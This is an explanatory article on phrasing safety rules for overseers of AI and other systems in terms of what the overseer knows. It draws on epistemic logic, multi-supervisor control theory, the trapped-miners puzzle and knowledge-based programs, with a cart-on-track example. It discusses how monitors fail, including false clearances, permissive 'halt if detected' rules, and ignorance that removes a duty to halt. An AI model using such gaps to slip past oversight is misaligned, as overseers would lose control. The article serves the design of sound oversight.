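# Writing AI safety rules in terms of what the overseer knows

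## State, observation and knowledge

In AI safety, an overseer is the person or system that authorises, blocks or stops another system's actions. People usually write an overseer's rules as state rules, whose conditions concern the real state of the world, such as "start the robot arm only if the room is empty" or "install the update only if it contains no malicious code". But the overseer has no direct access to that state and must decide from evidence such as a camera image, a test report or a monitoring program's score. The overseer can therefore follow only a knowledge rule, which depends on the overseer's own information, such as "start the arm only if the overseer knows that the room is empty". Turning a state rule into a workable knowledge rule, and keeping it reliable when the evidence is noisy or someone has tampered with it, draws on logic, distributed computing, control theory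 and AI alignment research.

Computer scientists found the same gap in networks of machines. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observed that designers normally state the task of such a network in terms of its global behaviour, while each processor can act only on its local information. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives an everyday example. A bank wants its cash machines to pay only customers whose accounts show enough money. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost contact with the bank, so it turns her away. The bank's rule mentioned only the state of her account, not what the machine knew about it. Moses also proved a general theorem linking an agent's actions to what the agent knows, and any such theorem needs an exact definition of "knows".

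That meaning comes from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates its modern form to work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which explained knowledge in terms of possible worlds. On Hintikka's account, crediting a person with knowledge means sorting all possible situations into those compatible with what the person knows and those incompatible with it. Robert Aumann built an equivalent framework for economics in 1976. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses applied the idea to distributed systems in a 1984 conference paper, the first version of the 1990 article. They treated possible worlds as possible moments in the running of a system. With Ronald Fagin and Moshe Vardi, they later wrote the standard textbook, *Reasoning About Knowledge*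 (1995).

### Runs and local states

The system consists of the overseer, the machine under supervision, the sensors and whatever part of the surroundings matters. A global state is a snapshot of the whole system at one instant. A run is one complete possible history of the system, represented by a function r that gives a global state r(t) for each time t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a pair (r, t), meaning time t in run r. The model is the set R of all runs that the designer counts as possible.

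Every global state contains a local state for each agent and a separate component for the environment. An agent's local state holds all the information the agent can use at that moment in choosing what to do, and the environment component holds everything else. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, illustrate the division with a robot navigating an office building. They put the robot's sensor input in its local state and, if the robot is uncertain of its position, put its true position in the environment.

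How much the local state includes is a modelling choice that affects what the agent knows. Halpern and Moses consider several options. The local state can be the agent's complete history of observed events, in which case the agent never loses track of what it once knew. It can also be just the current contents of memory, in which case two different histories may produce the same contents and leave the agent unable to tell which took place. An overseer with a full log and an overseer with a single green light on a dashboard can therefore know different things after the same events.

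Two points are indistinguishable to an agent when the agent's local state is the same at both. This is a strict test of equality, with no judgement of resemblance in it. The definition of knowledge then takes one line. Agent i knows a fact φ at a point when φ holds at every point of the model where i has the same local state. In symbols, with Kᵢφ for "agent i knows φ" and rᵢ(t) for the local state of i at the point (r, t):

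In a system R, agent i knows φ at time t of run r, written (R, r, t) ⊨ Kᵢφ, if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, t′) of R where i has the same local state, that is, where r′ᵢ(t′) = rᵢ(t).

The sign ⊨ means that the fact on its right holds at the point on its left.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Zoe can hear a yard but not see into it. The yard contains a hen, which clucks constantly, and no dog. If there were a dog, it would never bark. The presence or absence of each animal gives four possible situations. The clucking rules out the two without a hen, but nothing Zoe hears distinguishes the remaining two. She therefore knows that there is a hen but does not know that there is no dog. Zoe wants to feed the hen, but only if there is no dog. That is a state rule, and its condition is true here, but she cannot tell that it is.

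### What the definition implies

In this sense of knowledge, an agent can know φ only if φ is true. Every point has the same local state as itself, so the actual point is always among the points where φ must hold for the agent to know it. This property, written Kᵢφ → φ, holds at every point of every model. It follows from the definition and not from anything the overseer does, so it covers only points that are in the model.

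Since knowledge depends only on the local state, an agent knows the same facts at all the points it cannot tell apart. So an agent who knows φ also knows that it knows φ, and an agent who does not know φ knows that it does not. Philosophers have disputed both as claims about human knowledge. Hintikka rejected the second, and Timothy Williamson has argued against the first for observers whose observations are slightly inexact. These disputes matter less for an overseer. The useful consequence is that the overseer's information settles whether the overseer knows the room is empty, even when it does not settle whether the room is empty.

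Under this definition, an agent knows everything its local state implies, however hard the implication is to work out. Moses states that the definition takes no account of the computation needed. An overseer who holds the complete source code of a program therefore "knows" every bug that follows from the code, including bugs that nobody has found. Halpern and Moses do not present this as the only correct notion of knowledge, and they mention alternatives, such as counting a processor as knowing a fact only when the fact appears explicitly in its database, or tying knowledge to the processor's computing power. The information-based notion is most useful for identifying the limits of what an agent can establish from its data. If a fact is false at some point where the agent has the same local state, no amount of further thought about the same data can establish it. If the fact is true at all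 such points, proving it may still take a lot of work.

The definition also doesn't require the knower to have a mind. Moses raises the objection that the "agent" may be a ten-line program without thoughts or doubts, and replies that the designer ascribes the knowledge from outside. His extreme case is the switch on a bed lamp. In the off position, the switch knows that the lamp is not lit. In the on position, it knows that the lamp is lit if the bulb, cord, plug and switch work in every run of the model, but not if the model contains a run in which the bulb has burnt out. "Knows" here describes a relation between the switch's position and the lamp's state across a set of runs.

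### Knowledge depends on the model

As the lamp example also shows, what an agent knows depends on which runs the designer includes in the model. In another of Moses's examples, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1, and it reaches him at time 2. If the model includes runs in which messages get lost or arrive late, Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has the message, because in some other run he does not have it and everything looks the same to her. If the same run is part of a model in which every message arrives in exactly one step, Alice does know at time 2 that Bob has it. She has received no further evidence, but the designer has removed the runs in which the message is lost or late.

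The model also includes how the other agents behave. Moses imagines four agents linked in a line, each with a number, where Agent 1 must print the largest of the four and nothing else. Agent 1 holds 75 and receives the number 100 from Agent 2. The largest number is 100, but whether Agent 1 knows this depends on why Agent 2 sent the message. If Agent 2 simply reports its own number, it would send the same message even if Agent 3 held 150. If instead each agent, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, Agent 1 knows that 100 is the largest. It would also know this if all the numbers had an upper limit of 100. What a report is evidence for therefore depends on the procedure that produced it, so an overseer who reads "all tests passed" needs to know how that message was produced.

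*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) observes that the more states a system can reach, the less its agents definitely know. For facts that do not concern anyone's knowledge, adding runs to a model can remove knowledge but never add it. Each new run brings new points, and at one of them the agent may have the same local state while the fact is false. Removing runs has the opposite effect. A designer can therefore increase what an overseer knows in the model without adding sensors, by making assumptions that rule out runs.

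Halpern and Moses consider the extreme case of agents who observe nothing, so that their view is the same at every point. Even these agents know every fact that is true throughout the model. An overseer watching a room through a camera can gain knowledge in the same way. If the designer leaves out all runs in which the camera has frozen on an old picture, the overseer knows that the picture is live without having checked anything. This is not an error within the model. But if the camera freezes in practice, the real history is not among the model's runs, and what the overseer knows is no longer guaranteed to be true. That is a reason to go back and check whether actions the overseer judged safe really were.

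### Belief and degree of belief

Unlike knowledge, belief can be false. Friedman and Halpern start from the reasonable but sometimes wrong assumptions that people need in order to act, such as that the corridor is clear or that the car is where its owner parked it. To model these assumptions, they add to the runs a measure of plausibility, which ranks possibilities and need not use numbers. An agent believes φ if it knows that φ is more plausible than its negation. A robot may thus believe that the corridor is clear in a run where someone has just left a trolley in it. One point with a trolley in the corridor, however implausible, is enough to rule out knowledge that the corridor is clear in every run where the robot has the same local state. The robot can still believe the corridor is clear as long as a blocked corridor ranks as less plausible.

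The usual logics of knowledge and belief differ in one principle. The logic of knowledge requires that what an agent knows is true. The logic of belief replaces this with the weaker requirement that an agent never believes a contradiction. Both assume that agents are fully aware of what they know or believe, and of what they don't.

Degree of belief replaces the ranking with a number. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, attach a probability to every run of a finite model in which the agents can always tell the time. An agent's degree of belief in φ is then the probability that φ holds when the agent is in its present local state, given that this local state occurs:

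βᵢ(φ) = μ(φ@ℓ | ℓ).

Here ℓ is the agent's local state, μ is the probability over runs, and φ@ℓ means that φ is true at the moment when the agent is in ℓ. In a simplified piece of their main example, Alice sends Bob two messages, each of which is independently lost with probability 0.1. Bob answers "yes" if at least one has arrived and "no" if neither has, and his answer is also lost with probability 0.1. Alice's degree of belief that Bob got a message is 1 if she receives "yes" and 0 if she receives "no". If she hears nothing, she learns only that Bob's answer was lost, which is equally likely for either answer, so her degree of belief is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

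In the silent case Alice does not know that Bob got a message, since in one run out of a hundred like hers he did not. If she receives "yes", she does know. Every run in the model has positive probability, so a degree of belief of exactly 1 is knowledge, and with anything lower she could be wrong. An overseer might well act on a degree of belief of 0.99. A belief rule permits an action once the overseer's probability that it is safe reaches a set threshold.

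A degree of belief requires a probability for every choice that produces the possible runs, whereas knowledge requires only a list of those runs. Zamir and Moses point out that a degree of belief can be undefined when one of these probabilities is missing. Suppose that Alice acts, and writes to Bob, only if a flag in her initial state has a certain value, and that the designer has no probability for that value. If Bob has received nothing, his degree of belief that Alice is acting is undefined. His knowledge is still well defined: he does not know whether she is acting.

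### A cart on a track

A cart stands on a straight track at a whole-number position from 0 to 10. Positions 8, 9 and 10 are unsafe. An overseer decides whether to signal "go", and under the state rule it may do so only if the position is 7 or lower. The overseer cannot see the cart. A sensor gives it one reading, a whole number that is off by at most 1, so a cart at position x produces a reading of x − 1, x or x + 1. Readings therefore run from −1 to 11.

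*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) adapts an older example that uses this kind of sensor. A robot moves forward along an endless track, and its faulty sensor can show q − 1, q or q + 1 when the robot is at location q. The size of the error is one of the model's assumptions. In a similar set-up, *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (2016) notes that an agent with an exact sensor always knows its position.

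The cart's position is part of the environment, and the reading is the overseer's whole local state because the overseer keeps no earlier readings and has no other source of information. At the moment of decision, the model contains 33 combinations, each pairing a position from 0 to 10 with one of the three readings possible at that position. The overseer cannot distinguish between combinations with the same reading. The model contains no probabilities, so it does not specify which position is more likely.

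What the overseer knows depends on the reading, which can vary even when the cart stays in the same position. A cart at position 7 can produce a reading of 6, which leaves positions 5, 6 and 7 possible, or a reading of 8, which leaves 7, 8 and 9. At the ends of the track, the reading sometimes narrows the possibilities further. A reading of −1 is possible only at position 0, and a reading of 11 only at position 10. Around the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, each reading leaves three positions possible.

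| Reading | Positions the reading leaves possible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 7 | 6, 7, 8 |
| 8 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 9 | 8, 9, 10 |

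## Writing the rule in terms of what the overseer knows

When the reading is 7, the cart may be at position 6, 7 or 8. An overseer can't tell these positions apart from its information, so if it signals "go" at that reading, it does so in all three cases and breaks the state rule whenever the cart is at 8. Moses proved that this holds for any agent whose information determines its actions, and he calls the result the Knowledge of Preconditions principle.

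### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two definitions. A fact φ is a necessary condition for an action in a model if φ is true at every point where the agent performs the action. An action is conscious if the agent's local state alone determines whether the agent performs it. An agent that performs a conscious action at one point therefore performs it at every point where its local state is the same. Like "knows", "conscious" implies no awareness here, so a thermostat acts consciously.

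Let α be a conscious action for agent i in a model R. It is a theorem that if φ is a necessary condition for i to perform α in R, then so is Kᵢφ (i knows that φ).

To prove this, suppose i performs α at a point (r, t) without knowing φ. By the definition of knowledge, the model contains a point (r′, t′) where i has the same local state and φ is false. Since α is conscious, i also performs α at (r′, t′). But φ is false there, which contradicts the assumption that φ is a necessary condition for i to perform α.

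This applies directly to the cash machine that turned Alice away. While the machine is offline, its local state is the same whether or not she has the money. If it paid her, it would also pay a customer with an empty account. The bank's rule therefore requires the machine to pay only customers it knows are in credit. Turning Alice away is a needless refusal, which means blocking a safe action because the decision-maker could not establish that it was safe. The opposite error is a false clearance, which means authorising an unsafe action as safe.

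Moses also applies the principle to criminal trials. If a legal system must jail only people who committed the crime, then the judge or jury must know that the accused committed it. Real courts convict on evidence that falls short of knowledge in this strict sense, so they cannot guarantee that they never jail an innocent person. Anyone who finds the demand for knowledge too high has to weaken the guarantee, as probabilistic versions of the theorem do.

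The proof doesn't depend on timing, the means of communication or what the engineer had in mind. As Moses points out, the engineer still has to get the necessary information to the agent and make sure the agent detects that it has this information. The second task requires finding a test on observable data that can stand in for "knows".

For a single decision like the one about the cart, the knowledge rule is the most permissive way to keep the state rule with the information available. An overseer who signals exactly when it knows the cart is safe never breaks the state rule, because what it knows is true. By the theorem, an overseer who keeps the state rule cannot signal at any reading where it doesn't know the cart is safe. An overseer who never signals also keeps the state rule, because the rule sets a necessary condition for signalling but doesn't require it.

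### Whose action it is

The theorem applies to whoever performs the action, who may not be the overseer. If the rule is that the robot arm may start only when the room is empty, the arm's controller must know that the room is empty, because the controller starts the arm. The theorem applies to the person in the control room only if authorising is itself an action with safety as its precondition, as in "the overseer presses the button only if the room is empty". The rule for the cart already has this form, because it restricts the signal.

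An interlock shows the difference. Suppose the button starts the arm only when a pressure mat on the floor registers no weight. The overseer may press the button twice with exactly the same information and start the arm only once, so starting the arm is not a conscious action of the overseer's. The overseer can press without knowing whether the room is empty, and the arm will still start only in an empty room, provided that the mat and its circuit detect anyone who is there. Moses notes that the theorem as it stands does not cover asynchronous systems, because it depends on conscious actions, though he says variants of it do.

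Authorisation also comes before the authorised action, and the world can change in between. If the cart can roll forward by up to one position between the signal and the start, a cart at position 7 when the overseer signals may be at 8 when it sets off. The precondition for the signal is that the cart will be safe at the start, so the cart must be at 6 or lower when the overseer signals. The overseer knows this only when the reading is 5 or lower, which is one lower than the limit without drift. If the drift had no limit, no reading would be low enough for the overseer to know that the cart will be safe.

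Moses has a further theorem about actions that must happen in order. If the overseer's signal must precede the cart's start, and φ is a necessary condition for the signal, then when the cart starts, its controller must know that the overseer knows φ. The controller doesn't meet this condition if the model includes runs in which electrical noise looks to it like a "go" signal, because it then doesn't know that anyone has authorised anything.

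The ordering theorem assumes that both actions are conscious, that each agent remembers having acted, and that φ stays true once it has become true. "The room is empty" fails the last condition if someone can walk in. "The room was empty at noon" satisfies it, but doesn't establish that the room is still empty when the arm starts at 12:05. A designer has to either lock the door or have someone check again just before the arm starts.

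### Known safe, or not known unsafe

Two knowledge rules look like translations of the same state rule. One permits an action only if the overseer knows that it is safe. The other permits it unless the overseer knows that it is unsafe. They agree whenever the overseer knows one way or the other, and give opposite answers whenever it doesn't. On the cart, the readings around the boundary come out like this:

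| Reading | Possible positions | Act only if known safe | Act unless known unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | go | go |
| 7 | 6, 7, 8 | stop | go |
| 8 | 7, 8, 9 | stop | go |
| 9 | 8, 9, 10 | stop | stop |

The cart is in a safe position in 24 of the model's 33 combinations. "Act only if known safe" permits 21 combinations, all safe, and produces three needless refusals: position 6 with a reading of 7, and position 7 with a reading of 7 or 8. "Act unless known unsafe" permits all 24 safe combinations and three unsafe ones: position 8 with a reading of 7 or 8, and position 9 with a reading of 8. So the two rules make the same number of errors, all of opposite kinds. (These are counts of possibilities, not rates.)

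Either rule follows from the theorem, depending on which error the designer refuses to accept. If the designer allows no false clearances, safety is a necessary condition for saying "go", so the overseer must know that the cart is safe before saying it. If the designer allows no needless refusals, danger is a necessary condition for saying "stop", so the overseer must know that the cart is unsafe before saying that. Ruling out both errors requires an overseer who always knows whether the cart is safe. This overseer doesn't know at readings of 7 and 8, so no wording of the rule can rule out both errors.

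People can easily adopt the permissive rule without noticing. "Halt the system if the monitor detects a problem" has the form "act unless known unsafe", though it sounds strict because it orders a halt. The difference between the two rules is clearest when the overseer has no evidence. Suppose the cart's sensor fails and gives no reading, so that every position from 0 to 10 is possible. An overseer who must know that the cart is safe before letting it run will stop it, while one who must know that it is unsafe before stopping it will let it continue.

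An overseer who has time to wait can also look again. If the cart stands still and the overseer remembers both readings, a 7 followed by a 6 leaves only positions 6 and 7 possible, so the overseer can signal. But a cart at position 7 may keep producing readings of 7 and 8, however many times the overseer looks.

### Several overseers

Control engineers have worked out who must know what when several controllers share one system. In their theory of discrete-event systems, the system generates sequences of events, some legal and some not. Each controller, called a supervisor, sees only some events and can block only some, and it cannot force any to happen. Together, the supervisors must allow every legal sequence and no other. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) restates this problem in the logic of knowledge. Under its rule, a supervisor blocks an event if it knows that the event is illegal,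 and an event goes ahead unless at least one supervisor blocks it.

In one of their examples, an event c is legal only after another event, b. Supervisor 1 sees c and a third event, a, but not b. Supervisor 2 sees only b. Either can block c. Supervisor 1 cannot tell whether b has happened, so it never knows that c is illegal and never blocks it. Supervisor 2 knows that c is illegal until b happens, so it blocks c until then. This is enough to enforce the rule, even though only supervisor 2 ever knows whether c is legal.

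Ricker and Rudie prove that supervisors can solve the problem in this way exactly when the system has a property they call Kripke-observability. At every point, every event must satisfy at least one of three conditions: it cannot occur there, it is legal, or some supervisor who can block it knows that it is illegal. This property is necessary by Moses's argument, applied here to blocking. Suppose that an illegal event is about to occur and no supervisor who can block it knows that it is illegal. One of them must still block it. But that supervisor has the same local state at some point where the event is legal, so it will block the event there too.

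Ricker and Rudie first tried a stronger condition, under which some supervisor must always know whether an event is legal. That condition excluded systems that supervisors can control, because a legal event goes ahead by default even if no supervisor knows it is legal. They credit Joseph Halpern with noticing the problem.

The default therefore determines what overseers must know. If actions go ahead unless someone objects, every unsafe action needs at least one overseer who knows that it is unsafe and can block it. If actions stay blocked until someone clears them, every safe action needs at least one overseer who knows that it is safe. If every overseer must sign, and each may sign only for a safe action, all of them must know that it is safe. Moses shows that overseers who must act at the same instant, like two officers turning keys together, need common knowledge of safety, meaning that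 both know the action is safe, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Overseers who lack the knowledge individually may have it between them. Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact when the fact is true at every point compatible with all the members' local states. How much this helps depends on the kind of evidence each member brings. If a second overseer has a sensor of the same type, pooling their readings doesn't help. Each reading sets an upper limit on the cart's position, and the pooled limit is the lower of the two, so the pair can clear the cart only when one of them could have cleared it alone. If the second overseer instead sees only whether the position is odd or even, that overseer alone never knows that the cart is safe. But when the first overseer's sensor reads 7 and the second overseer reports "odd", the only possible position is 7, and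 the cart can go.

Pooling can also come too late. Ricker and Rudie describe a system in which one supervisor sees event a and the other sees event b, and a further event is legal if a came before b but illegal if b came before a. If the supervisors wait until both events have happened to communicate, they can't recover the order, even by sharing everything they have seen. Requiring the first supervisor to ask as soon as it sees a can still fail, because b may occur while the question is on its way. In another of their systems, pooling works, and a supervisor can sometimes learn something just from being asked, because the other supervisor asks only after seeing a particular event.

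A later scheme gets some of the benefit of pooling without any messages. Ritsuka and Rudie (2021), in *Do What You Know*, take up a voting system that Yoo and Lafortune devised in 2004 and match each vote to what the voter knows. A supervisor checks the conditions in this order:

| Vote | What the supervisor knows |
|---|---|
| On | The event is legal or cannot occur |
| Off | The event is illegal |
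| Weak off | If the event is legal, another supervisor knows that it can go ahead |
| Abstain | None of these |

"On" overrides "weak off", either kind of "off" overrides an abstention, and the event goes ahead if everyone abstains. An "on" and an "off" can conflict only if the event cannot occur anyway, so it doesn't matter which takes precedence.

To test the weak vote on the cart, suppose overseer A has the usual sensor and overseer B has a switch that closes when the cart is at position 6 or 7. At a reading of 7 or 8, A doesn't know whether the cart is safe, but does know that a safe cart must be at 6 or 7, where B would know it is safe. So A votes "weak off". If the switch is closed, B votes "on" and the cart goes. If the switch is open, B knows that a safe cart must be at 5 or lower, where A's reading would be at most 6 and A would know it is safe. So B also votes "weak off", and the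 cart stays put. With the switch, the rule now gives the right result in all 33 combinations. The simpler rule "block unless somebody knows that it is safe" would work equally well on this cart. The mixed votes are more useful in systems where an overseer can sometimes confirm safety, but at other times overseers can only recognise danger.

Ritsuka and Rudie also correct an earlier condition for this scheme, which required supervisors to decide correctly even after they had failed to prevent an illegal event. Such situations never arise if the supervisors have done their job, so the corrected version excludes them from what the supervisors consider possible. This makes more problems solvable, but it also means that in an illegal state a supervisor counts as knowing every statement, true or false. A rule derived this way gives no guidance for the moments after a first failure, which are among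 the most important for an overseer of a dangerous system.

Opponents can also reason about what another observer knows. *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a station that sends messages to a robot only when it is certain that the robot is in an area with reception. Because the rule depends on what the station knows, an intruder who can work out when the station is certain can also work out when it transmits. On the robot's shortest route, both station and intruder see it cross a bridge, and the intruder knows that the station is certain. On a longer route the station also becomes certain, but the intruder cannot rule out another path that would have left the station in doubt. The paper's general method for checking a system for such properties takes doubly exponential time, or single exponential time for some types of property.

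### When no option is known to be safe

The cart can stay where it is and the cash machine can withhold its money, but some decisions have no harmless fallback. A puzzle about trapped miners shows what happens to a knowledge rule in those cases. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) takes the puzzle from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and the lowest miner drowns.

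| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | none die | ten die |
| Block shaft B | ten die | none die |
| Block neither | one dies | one dies |

Kolodny and MacFarlane think it obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, which is certain to save nine people and kill one. A rule against any action not known to be harmless forbids this because of the one death. It also forbids blocking A and blocking B, since either may kill all ten, so it forbids every option. The permissive rule, "act unless you know that it does harm", does worse. The rescuers don't know that blocking A will hurt anyone, or that blocking B will, so the rule allows both gambles and forbids only blocking neither.

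Both rules fail because they test whether an action is harmless and ignore how much harm it may do. One solution is to name a fallback in advance and exempt it from the test, as a designer does tacitly by letting the cart stand still. The designer must then defend the fallback on its merits, and "switch it off" is a poor one for an aircraft in flight. Another solution is to compare the options. Blocking neither shaft has the least bad worst case, with one death against ten. It also has the fewest expected deaths unless the rescuers are more than 90 per cent sure which shaft the miners are in. If the miners are in A with probability p, blocking A leads to 10(1 − p) deaths on average, which is less than one only when p is above 0.9.

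It seems right that the rescuers ought to block A if the miners are in A, and block B if the miners are in B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts, which contradicts the verdict that they ought to block neither. This matters for writing rules because a manual that lists the best action for every state of the world has the same defect. Each entry is correct, but the manual doesn't include blocking neither shaft, which is the right choice for someone who doesn't know where the miners are.

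### Whether duty follows the facts or the evidence

Some philosophers, called objectivists, hold that people ought to do what is best in light of all the facts, known or not. G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson are among them. The usual objection is that nobody can use this standard when deciding. Moore answered that people may justifiably say they ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this cannot help the rescuers, who are certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best option in light of all the facts. They add the case of a driver at a blind crossing on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, so speeding through is probably best in light of all the facts, but the driver ought to slow down. Ranking options by how well they in fact turn out ignores how bad the rare outcome is, so the ranking would be the same if the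 driver risked only a splash from a puddle.

Subjectivists hold that people ought to do what is best given what they know, a view associated with H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross. This gives the right answer for the rescuers but makes advice hard to explain. Suppose someone who knows the miners are in A arrives and says, "No, you ought to block A." On the subjectivist view, the rescuers had already answered correctly, so the adviser has nothing to correct. Subjectivists can reply that hearing the advice changes what the rescuers know. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser was disagreeing with the rescuers' original judgement, and that the reply fails if the rescuers have reason to distrust the adviser. The rescuers would then learn nothing from the advice, so on the subjectivist view it would be false, even though the adviser knows where the miners are.

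Giving "ought" two senses, one for the facts and one for the evidence, would make the adviser and the rescuers talk past each other. Two senses are also not enough. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but knows how the water will behave, and can see that blocking A is now the option that saves exactly nine. That advice fits neither the full facts nor the rescuers' evidence. Contextualists let the relevant body of evidence vary with the conversation, and Kolodny and MacFarlane challenge them with cases of advisers whom nobody expected, such as physicists running a neutrino experiment in a neighbouring shaft who happened to hear voices.

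Kolodny and MacFarlane take the drastic step of denying that modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", is generally valid for such sentences. On their account, what is ideal depends on a body of information, and "if the miners are in A" tells us to judge as though that information included the miners being in A. The advice therefore doesn't follow just because the miners are in A; someone has to have learned that they are. Others think giving up modus ponens is unnecessary. Dowell, in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*, argues that a contextualist account handles the puzzle better, and Bronfman and Dowell (2014), in *The Language of Reasons and Ought*, defend the standard linguistic treatment of "ought" against MacFarlane's relativism and two other rivals. Carr, in *The If P, Ought P Problem*, argues that "ought" depends on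 information in two separate ways, which Kolodny and MacFarlane's account wrongly forces to vary together.

Writing an overseer's rule does not require settling this dispute, because Moses's theorem is about which requirements an agent can satisfy and holds under any view of duty. The dispute does show that the overseer and a later inspector may need different standards. The overseer, who has to decide now, can only use a rule about their own information. An inspector with better information should still judge the decision by the state rule, because otherwise nobody would treat a well-reasoned false clearance as something to fix.

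### Obligations that depend on knowledge

So far, the rules have restricted what an overseer may do. An overseer can also have a duty to act, for example to stop a machine that has become dangerous, and ignorance affects duties differently from restrictions. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, give every complete history a value and call an action good at a given moment if all the best continuations include it. An agent is obliged to perform an action if only that agent can perform it and the agent knows that it is good. For example, Uma, a doctor, has no obligation to treat her ill neighbour until his daughter tells her that he is ill.

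On this definition, the rescuers at the mine have no obligation. Blocking A is good if the miners are in A, and blocking B is good if they are in B, but the rescuers don't know which holds. Blocking neither is never good, because it is not the best option in either case. The logic can express that an agent knows which action is best, but it can't pick out the action that is best given what the agent knows, and the miners puzzle depends on that difference.

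Pacuit and colleagues add a weaker kind of obligation, based on justified belief, which new information can cancel. For example, Uma is about to give a patient the drug that usually works best, and by default she ought to. A nurse knows that the patient is allergic to it, so the nurse is obliged to tell Uma. Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, in *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (2021), extend a logic of this kind to describe how obligations change as knowledge changes.

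The default version can leave every member of a group with no obligation to act, even when each knows that someone should. Pacuit and colleagues apply it to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. According to reports at the time, 38 neighbours saw or heard the attack without helping, though later research found those reports exaggerated. Each neighbour knew that someone should call the police, but in many of the best histories the caller was somebody else, so no individual had even a default obligation to call. A panel of overseers who can each halt a system, but who each assume a colleague will do it, is in the same position unless someone assigns the job.

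A duty that begins only with knowledge also gives the overseer a reason not to check. If an overseer must halt a system only after learning that it is unsafe, an overseer who never checks never has to halt anything. A rule that permits the system to run only if the overseer knows it is safe gives the opposite incentive, because the system cannot run until the overseer checks it. If a duty to halt is needed, it has to come with a duty to find out whether the system is unsafe. Pacuit and colleagues recognise this in the case of a hospital, which cannot plead ignorance when a patient has a heart attack on the ward. They leave that duty outside their formal system and treat it as a matter of setting up procedures, with rewards and penalties, so that somebody always knows.

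Formalizing a duty to know something can lead to a paradox that Lennart Åqvist described in 1967. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)*, a bank is being robbed, and the guard ought to know that it is being robbed. One can know only what is true, and in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, whatever follows from something that ought to be the case also ought to be the case. So the bank ought to be robbed. It is safer to formalize the duty as a duty to know *whether* the bank is being robbed, which implies only that it ought to be the case that the bank is either being robbed or not.

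## Turning the knowledge rule into a program

The knowledge rule is easy to program for a single decision about the cart. The overseer knows that the cart is at position 7 or lower exactly when the reading is 6 or lower, so a computer can check the reading instead. The rule is harder to program when the overseer decides repeatedly, because its earlier decisions affect where the cart can be and therefore what the overseer can infer from each reading.

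Suppose the cart starts at position 0, and each "go" signal either moves it forward by one position or leaves it where it is. Without a signal it stands still. The overseer must keep the cart out of positions 8 to 10, so it may signal only if the cart is at 6 or lower. A cautious engineer programs the overseer to signal at readings of 4 or lower. The cart then never gets past position 6, where the lowest possible reading is 5. So the overseer knows that the cart is at 6 or lower whatever the reading, and under the knowledge rule it should always signal. But it knows this only because its program doesn't signal at readings of 5 or higher. If it always signaled, the cart could reach the end of the track, and a reading of 7 would no longer guarantee that the cart is at 6 or lower.

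Halpern and Fagin introduced programs with explicit tests for knowledge in 1989, and later developed them with Moses and Vardi. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) gives the example "if K(x = 0) then y := y + 1 else skip", where "skip" means doing nothing. "If K(safe) then act" is a knowledge-based program of the same form. A computer can't run it as written, because whether K(safe) holds depends on which runs can occur, and those depend on what the program does, which depends on whether K(safe) holds.

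### What counts as an implementation

*Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) says the definition looks circular but is "not viciously so". The designer avoids the circularity by treating the knowledge-based program as a specification and checking ordinary programs against it. To do this, the designer replaces each knowledge test with a test on observable data, works out every run the resulting program can produce, and takes those runs as the model. The program is an implementation if its tests agree with the original knowledge tests at every point of that model.

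In symbols, let Pg be the knowledge-based program, P the ordinary program, and I(P, E) the model made up of P's runs in the environment E. Then P implements Pg if, for every agent i and every point (r, t) of I(P, E),

Pgᵢ(r, t), evaluated in I(P, E), = Pᵢ(rᵢ(t)).

The left side is the set of actions the knowledge tests allow agent i at that point. The right side is the set P allows, given only i's local state.

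On the moving cart, "signal at 4 or lower" fails this check, because the overseer also knows the cart is at 6 or lower at readings where it doesn't signal. "Signal at 5 or lower" passes. The cart can now reach position 7 but not 8, because the lowest reading at position 7 is 6. A reading of 6 leaves positions 5, 6 and 7 possible, so the overseer doesn't know the cart is at 6 or lower and doesn't signal.

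No other behaviour passes the check. If position 7 were unreachable, the overseer would always know that the cart was at 6 or lower, so it would always signal, and the cart would reach 7 after all. So position 7 must be reachable, which rules out signalling at 6, 7 or 8.

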